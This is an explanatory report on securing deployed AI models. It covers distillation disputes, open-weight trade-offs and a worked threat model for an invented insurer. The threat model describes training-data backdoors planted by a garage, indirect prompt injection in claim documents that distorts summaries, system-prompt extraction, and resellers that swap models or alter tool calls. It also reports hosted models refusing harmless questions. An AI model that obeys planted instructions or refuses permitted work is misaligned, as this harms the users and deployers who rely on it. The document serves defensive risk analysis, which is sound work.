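The evidence for these accusations is mostly private. Anthropic attributes the February campaigns with "high confidence" based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, though ordinary customers also like new models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published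 server logs, account records or training data that would establish that the latest alleged campaigns took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

The US government has taken the companies' side. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation" in a joint advisory on 8 September, Financial Express reports. China called the claims unfounded and said distillation was common practice in the industry. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who sees the claims as an attempt to hold back competitors.

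It's also unclear how much the copying helped. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* concludes that Chinese companies have most likely distilled American systems, but reports that many experts consider the claims overblown. One of those experts works for a company that sells access to Chinese models, so he too has a commercial interest. The number of exchanges measures how much text someone collected, but not how much that text improved the resulting model.

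Some legal scholars think distillation could violate US trade-secret law, but the courts have not decided the question. Copyright law is poorly suited to these cases because a distiller copies a system's general behaviour rather than its exact text. For now, suppliers rely mainly on their contracts, which are of limited use against a customer who signed up under a false name.

Anthropic claims that newer safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to IBTimes UK, this is the company's reading of early evidence, and anonymous sources say that the Chinese companies responded by turning to OpenAI's models. Some buyers avoid the supplier's defences altogether by buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).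 A supplier can hardly detect this, because the original requests were genuine. A deployer should check whether its contract with an intermediary bars the intermediary from keeping or selling the deployer's logs.

Most deployers are not directly involved in this dispute, but a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own expertise has something worth copying. It can protect the model by verifying its customers, limiting their queries and returning only as much detail as they need, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get round query limits and detection. They also cite work in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. A company should therefore keep secrets out of its system prompt and assume that users can read it.

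### What a download removes

When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests, no host sees those requests and the supplier cannot withdraw the copy. A deployer cannot prevent strangers from doing this, but it must still protect its own product. Downloading the model changes which protections the deployer has.

| Control | Model rented from its supplier | Downloaded model |
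|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Supplier can improve them at any time | Unchanged until the deployer installs a new version |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Host's, plus any the deployer adds | Only those the deployer runs |
| Monitoring for abuse across many customers | Host | Nobody |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous model | Supplier | Each holder of a copy decides |
| Identity checks on the product's users | Deployer | Deployer |
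| Rate limits and logs | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Narrow permissions for tools | Deployer | Deployer |
| Checks on outputs before they take effect | Deployer, sometimes with the host | Deployer |

The model on the deployer's server keeps its original refusals, but users can look for ways around them on their own copies of the model. If the deployer fine-tunes the model, it should test the refusals again afterwards, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them.

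Monitoring across customers is harder to replace. A host that discovers a new jailbreak in one customer's traffic can block it for all of them, while a company running its own copy sees only its own traffic. Renting an open-weight model from an independent host may restore some of this protection, but hosts differ in the filters and monitoring they run, so the deployer should ask about both.

### The dispute over open weights

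People disagree about whether suppliers should publish the weights of capable models. Opponents emphasise that release is irreversible. A supplier that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can add a filter or switch the model off, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can only publish a safer version and hope that they use it. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that open release would spread their capabilities beyond any government's control. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models.

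In the espionage case, Anthropic could detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn some of the victims because the requests passed through its service. If the group had run a downloaded model of similar ability, there would have been no accounts to close, and the victims might have learned of the attack much later.

However, published weights give a deployer protections that a hosted service cannot. The deployer can scan the model for backdoors using methods that require access to the weights. It doesn't have to send its prompts to another company, trust a host to serve the right model, or worry that the supplier will withdraw the version it tested. Outside researchers can also study the model without the supplier's permission.

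Open weights may also help defenders. A security team testing its own network makes much the same requests as an intruder, and the operators in the espionage case exploited that resemblance. A host that becomes stricter in response will refuse some honest defenders, who could do the work with a model they run themselves. Anthropic also argues that releasing Claude helps defenders, and says that its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. People who agree that defenders need capable models can therefore still disagree about whether defenders need the weights.

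Restrictions on hosted models are also far from secure, as the espionage and Storm-2139 cases both show. The risk from releasing a model depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other published models or by tricking a hosted one. A model no better than those already published adds little, but a new model that could break into networks with little supervision would give attackers a capability that nobody could take back. Tom's Hardware describes leading Chinese open-weight models as not quite as capable as the best American ones but far cheaper, which suggests that the gap is narrow enough to raise the question of added risk with each new release.

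A supplier can leave material that is mainly useful for dangerous purposes out of the training data, a precaution that Vassilev and colleagues discuss. Removing the model's refusals will not then give a user knowledge that the model never acquired, although a user who has the missing material could train the model on it. Leaving the material out may also make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content. Methods that try to make a finished model forget such knowledge are less dependable, because researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material.

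If a model's weights are already public, one more company downloading them gives attackers nothing new. A company choosing between running the model itself and using a host needs to decide whether it can do the filtering and monitoring that the host would otherwise do. A hospital that cannot send patient records outside may have good reason to take on that work, while a small firm with nobody to read the logs would probably be safer with a host that reads them.

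## A worked threat model for two systems

Larkfield Insurance is an invented company that insures homes and cars, employs 40 claims handlers and relies on two models from outside suppliers.

System A is a classifier that marks each document arriving with a claim as "routine" or "refer". Larkfield downloaded an open-weight model from a hub, fine-tuned it on 60,000 old documents and runs it on its own server. Handlers pay routine claims after a quick look, and an investigator examines the rest.

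System B is an assistant that summarises claims for the handlers. It calls a hosted language model through a reseller. Its three tools let it open a claim file, look up a policy and email a claimant, but it cannot make payments.

Bitton and colleagues start a threat analysis by identifying the assets before they consider the attackers. Their 15 assets include several that a team might forget because they aren't the model, such as the labelling process, the store of old model versions and performance monitoring. They also criticise risk tools that treat every file on a server alike. Someone who changes a training file can influence the model's later decisions, so the damage can spread beyond the machine that holds the file.

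### System A: a classifier on Larkfield's own server

The model takes this route to the people who use it:

supplier → hub → Larkfield's storage → fine-tuning → server → claims handler

Every three months, Larkfield retrains the classifier on recent documents and the labels handlers gave them. Some documents that claimants send therefore become training data.

| Party | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
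| Supplier | The base model | The base model, before release |
| Hub | The base model | The file that Larkfield downloads |
| Two server administrators | Everything on the server | The stored weights, training data and settings |
| Claims handlers | The claims they work on | The labels for retraining |
| Claimants and repair garages | Whether and when Larkfield pays | The documents they send |

Larkfield plans for a claimant who inflates one invoice, a garage that sends several hundred invoices a year and wants to inflate many of them, and an intruder on the hub. Neither the claimant nor the garage has the fine-tuned weights or knows which base model Larkfield chose. Larkfield also cannot rule out a dishonest supplier. It trusts its two administrators and records this in the threat model.

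The claimant controls an input, which is enough for evasion. The garage controls inputs and, through retraining, part of the training data, which is enough for a backdoor. The garage could print the same odd line in the footer of honest invoices for a year while handlers label them "routine", then add the line to a dishonest one. A team that associates backdoors only with suppliers would miss this attack. The hub intruder can poison the model or add malicious code, but needs an accomplice to send the trigger for a backdoor.

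Larkfield defends against the intruder by pinning the version, checking the hash against the supplier's website and using a format that holds only weights. To defend against the claimant and the garage, an investigator inspects a random 2% of the claims that the classifier called routine. A claimant with a single dishonest invoice has a 2% chance of landing in the sample, while a garage with 100 has an 87% chance that at least one does, since $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$.

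Larkfield also limits each sender to 50 documents per retraining. It chose a fixed number instead of a percentage because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. Nobody has tested whether 50 is low enough for this classifier.

### System B: an assistant that works through a reseller

The supplier of the language model also hosts it, and its answers take this route:

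supplier → reseller → Larkfield's application → claims handler

| Party | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The requests it receives | The model and its answers, at any time |
| Reseller | Requests, answers, tool inputs and tool results | All of these, the choice of model and the reported usage |
| Larkfield's developers | Everything in the application | The system prompt, tools and limits |
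| Claims handlers | The claims they work on | Their own questions |
| Claimants, garages and doctors | The emails they receive | The documents that the assistant reads |

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a router forwards each customer's requests under one of its own accounts with the supplier. Larkfield's supplier therefore probably doesn't know that Larkfield is a user, and would send any warning about a breach or a new version to the reseller. The contract should require the reseller to pass these warnings on.

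For now, Larkfield trusts the reseller, an established company that names the exact model in its contract and accepts audits. The assumed attackers are someone who has stolen Larkfield's API key and anyone who writes a document for a claim. The main category of threat is indirect prompt injection through those documents.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tests this kind of attack on eighteen language models. The attacker alters a document in the agent's knowledge base and waits until an honest user's request retrieves it. The researchers put each malicious instruction in a single passage to make retrieval more likely, so their tests don't show how often a search would find the instruction in practice. This uncertainty doesn't apply at Larkfield, where the assistant reads every document in a claim.

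Larkfield's application enforces the limits on the assistant's tools. The assistant can open only the claim that the handler has open, and can email only the address on that claim. A planted instruction cannot make the assistant send one customer's file to another customer, but it can still make the assistant leave an earlier claim for the same damage out of a summary. Handlers therefore read the original documents for any claim above 3,000 euros.

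This table combines the entries for both systems.

| Attack | Attacker | Main checks | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an altered document passes as routine | Claimant or garage | Random inspection of 2% | Most one-off frauds |
| A: poisoned retraining data | Garage | 50 documents per sender | A garage that trades under several names |
| A: a replaced model file | Hub intruder | Version, hash and format | Changes before publication |
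| B: a planted instruction distorts a summary | Author of a document | Handlers read the originals above 3,000 euros | Smaller claims |
| B: a stolen API key | Outsider | Spending cap, approved network addresses, daily comparison of logs | A thief inside Larkfield's network who stays under the cap |
| B: copied data, a cheaper model or altered answers | Reseller, currently trusted | Contract and audit right | Nearly everything, if the trust is misplaced |
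| Both: a backdoor from the supplier | Supplier, with an accomplice who sends the trigger | Random inspection, limits on tools | Any triggered claim that nobody inspects |

### Changing one assumption at a time

**The reseller becomes untrusted.** Suppose a new owner buys the reseller and halves its prices. The reseller has the same access as before, but Larkfield now has to assume that it might serve a cheaper model, alter answers or keep copies of claims.

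Larkfield can open its own account with the supplier and compare the two sets of answers, as Wu and colleagues did. In their simulations, the test flagged only 4.0% of runs when the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied about a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra's, and 77.7% when Luna supplied half. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the questions partly by looking at the same Luna answers.

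The reseller might also make the assistant unreliable. Wu and colleagues found that 29 of 135 answers from Claude Opus 5 through one reseller were refusals of harmless questions, compared with one refusal through the official API. Another reseller disabled three of the researchers' keys after safety refusals, and the researchers could not establish why. An insurer's files describe assaults and house fires, which could trigger refusals, so Larkfield would need a fallback.

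The limits on the tools still work because they run in Larkfield's own application, but the reseller could change the text of a permitted email, for example by replacing the phone number that a claimant should call. Comparing answers cannot reveal whether the reseller keeps copies of claims. Larkfield's best response is to connect directly to the supplier.

**The attacker knows the classifier's weights.** Suppose a contractor leaves with a copy of the fine-tuned weights and gives it to the garage. The garage can revise an invoice on its own computer until it gets past the classifier, so limiting the number of documents it can send would hardly slow it down. The random inspection works as well as before, because the sample doesn't depend on how the garage prepared its invoices.

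The leak adds a privacy attack, since someone who holds the weights can test whether a particular customer's document was in the training data. It does not give the garage write access. Larkfield could retrain from a different base model, but an invoice that fools the old classifier might also fool the new one.

**The assistant gains permission to pay claims.** Suppose Larkfield lets the assistant pay claims of up to 2,000 euros. No attacker gains a new kind of access, so the list of categories stays the same, but a planted instruction can now release money. Like the bank in the invoice example, Larkfield needs payment software with limits that the model cannot change. The software should pay only into a bank account that Larkfield has already verified for the policy. Once the assistant has paid out 10,000 euros, the software should block further payments until a person has reviewed the earlier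 ones.

Changing one assumption at a time makes each effect clear but hides the effects of changing several together. An untrusted reseller could write a payment instruction into an answer itself, without tricking a model. Liu and colleagues found altered tool calls, so this is a realistic concern. Larkfield should not let the assistant pay claims while an untrusted reseller handles its traffic.

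### How FRAME scores a risk

*FRAME* is a method for ranking attacks on a machine-learning system. The system's owner answers 33 questions with a particular attacker in mind. Eleven are about how much harm different results would do, 18 are about how easily the attacker could get what the attacks require, and four are about the system itself. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system, so the owner doesn't have to be an expert in attacks.

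FRAME converts the answers about feasibility to scores between 0 and 1. For each attack $a$, it multiplies the scores of the factors $f$ that the attack depends on, then takes a logarithm and rescales the result:

$$F(a) = \prod_f \mathrm{Score}(f), \qquad N(a) = \frac{\log(F(a) + \epsilon) - \min}{\max - \min}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and the minimum and maximum are over all the attacks on the list. The success rate $s(a)$ comes from published experiments on similar systems, with less weight for looser matches. With $I(a)$ for impact, the final score is

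$$S(a) = \min\big(10 \, N(a)\, s(a)\, I(a),\ 10\big).$$

If an attack can be either digital or physical, FRAME calculates the likelihood $N(a)\,s(a)$ separately for each and combines the two.

The paper's impact formula appears to contain a mistake. According to the text, impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but the printed formula multiplies $1 - \mathrm{Score}(i)$ across all harms $i$, so impact falls instead. For two harms scored 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.1. Subtracting the product from 1 gives 0.9, which fits the text and is presumably what the researchers meant.

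Because of the rescaling, the easiest attack on a system always gets $N = 1$ and the hardest gets 0, however well the owner has protected the system. Larkfield could therefore use FRAME to compare attacks on its classifier, but not to decide whether the classifier or the assistant is at greater risk.

The researchers tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter, a satellite controller and a model that scores product reviews. People who worked on each system answered the questions, saw the five attacks that FRAME ranked highest, and said whether they agreed that these were the most serious. Three experts then read the results and rated them together, giving an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy, 9.2 for the accuracy of individual attack scores and 8.9 for their relevance.

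These ratings show that knowledgeable people found the rankings reasonable. They are weak evidence that the rankings are correct, because everyone saw FRAME's answer before giving an opinion. A better test would have had the experts rank the attacks first, or compared FRAME with a simpler method. The success rates also contain errors, because a language model extracted them from published papers. The researchers checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8.

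FRAME's demonstration of how a defence lowers a score is also flawed. It multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate after the defence. Suppose an attack scores 6.0 with a success rate of 60%, and a defence cuts that rate to 30%. The score should halve to 3.0, but FRAME's formula gives 1.8.

FRAME suits System A fairly well. In the attack it ranked highest for the email filter (7.48), an outsider sends variations of a message and watches which ones get through, much as a garage could do with invoices. FRAME suits System B poorly because its list of attacks omits prompt injection, model substitution and file replacement.

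### Ranking Larkfield's entries

Larkfield can keep FRAME's main idea and drop the rescaling, so that both systems fit in one table:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{feasibility} \times \text{success} \times \text{impact}.$$

Feasibility is how easily the attacker could get the necessary access and how willing they would be to use it. Success is the chance that the attack gets past the current checks, and impact is the harm to Larkfield and its customers. Each is set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The last three columns show the new score when one assumption changes.

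| Attack | Feasibility | Success | Impact | Score | Reseller untrusted | Weights known | Assistant can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered document passes as routine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.35 | – | 1.89 | – |
| Planted instruction distorts a summary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.81 | – | – | 1.89 |
| Garage poisons retraining data | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – | 1.25 | – |
| Reseller copies claim data | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 3.15 | – | – |
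| Backdoor from a supplier | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Stolen API key | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Reseller serves a cheaper model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.35 | – | 0.45 |
| Reseller alters answers or tool calls | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.05 | – | 0.63 |
| Replaced model file | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | – | – | – |

If the reseller is not trusted, the feasibility of its attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The garage is more likely to succeed if it knows the weights, both when it alters invoices and when it tests poisoned documents in advance. Permission to make payments raises the impact to 0.7 for a planted instruction, 0.5 for a cheaper model's mistakes, and 0.9 for altered tool calls.

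If the reseller becomes untrusted and the assistant can also make payments, the score for altered answers or tool calls is $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 3.15$, which is 15 times the original score. The first change alone multiplies the original score by five, and the second alone multiplies it by three.

Nobody measured these numbers, so they are far less precise than their decimals imply. Suppose each input is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then there is about a 38% chance that the second entry belongs above the first, and about a 6% chance that the last one does. These percentages are rough, since an input of 0.9 cannot double. Larkfield can reasonably treat the top entries as more urgent than the bottom ones, but it should not argue over the order of neighbouring entries.

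Bitton and colleagues score attacks with the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare attributes in pairs instead of assigning each a number. People often find such comparisons easier, and the results show when answers contradict each other. The scores still depend on the experts' opinions.

The scores are more useful for finding the assumptions that most affect the ranking. Copying by the reseller moves from fourth place to first if Larkfield stops trusting one company, so the evidence for that trust deserves more attention than the exact impact of a stolen key.

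A low score can also mislead if it depends on an existing check. The replaced file ranks last because Larkfield's file checks would probably reject it. If someone removed those checks to save time, success might rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and the score from 0.09 to 0.81, the same as the planted instruction's.

### How a reviewer can find the weak points

The threat model for the classifier should state that an attacker may have the base model's weights but does not have the fine-tuned ones. The base weights are public, so anyone who learns or guesses the model's name can practise attacks on a copy fine-tuned on similar invoices. Describing every attacker as "black-box" would omit this possibility. It would also distort a FRAME assessment, because FRAME gives every white-box attack a score of zero unless the attacker knows the model completely or has full access to its workings.

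The reviewer should next compare the parties on each route with the list of attackers. Every party should appear either as an attacker or as someone Larkfield trusts for a stated reason. Administrators and people who write software for the assistant's tools are easy to forget. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites work in which one malicious entry in a shared plugin registry could reach every agent that automatically installs plugins from that registry. Checking the hashes of software packages would not reveal what the plugin makes the agent do. If Larkfield's developers took the email tool from such a registry, the tool's author belongs in the table.

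Some checks in a draft may be useful but aimed at the wrong attacker. A hash can expose an intruder on the hub but not a dishonest supplier, and the reseller's logs may help Larkfield trace a stolen key but cannot show that the reseller is honest. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) similarly criticises anomaly detection and logging as defences against malicious routers. They don't establish where an answer came from, so a rewritten tool call in the correct format still passes. The paper proposes that the supplier sign its answers, which would expose a change by the reseller but not a harmful answer from the supplier itself. The reviewer can ask whether each check would still work against an attacker who knew about it and used all the access that the draft gives them.

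A threat model also needs events that trigger a revision, and someone who will notice each one. "Review when the host changes the model" is a poor trigger because Larkfield may never learn of the change. A fixed date for repeating the tests is more reliable. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after 11 to 18 days, six of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag, even with the same statistical correction in both rounds. They did not test the official API against itself in the same way, so some of those changes may be due to chance. They could not retest another combination because the reseller had started accepting requests only from a particular coding program.

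| Event | Who notices | What Larkfield reviews |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | The administrator who installs it | File checks and tests of the model's behaviour |
| Retraining | The administrator who runs it | Documents per sender, and results on a fixed set of old claims |
| New owner, price or terms at the reseller | The purchasing department | The decision to trust the reseller |
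| Unannounced change to the hosted model | Possibly nobody | Answers compared with the official API every two weeks |
| New tool or permission | The developer who adds it | The impact of every entry for System B |
| Departure of someone with access, or a leak | The manager responsible | What attackers know, and which passwords and keys to replace |

The developer who adds a tool has the most reason to skip the review, since it delays the release. Larkfield can prevent this by having the application reject any tool that isn't in the current threat model.
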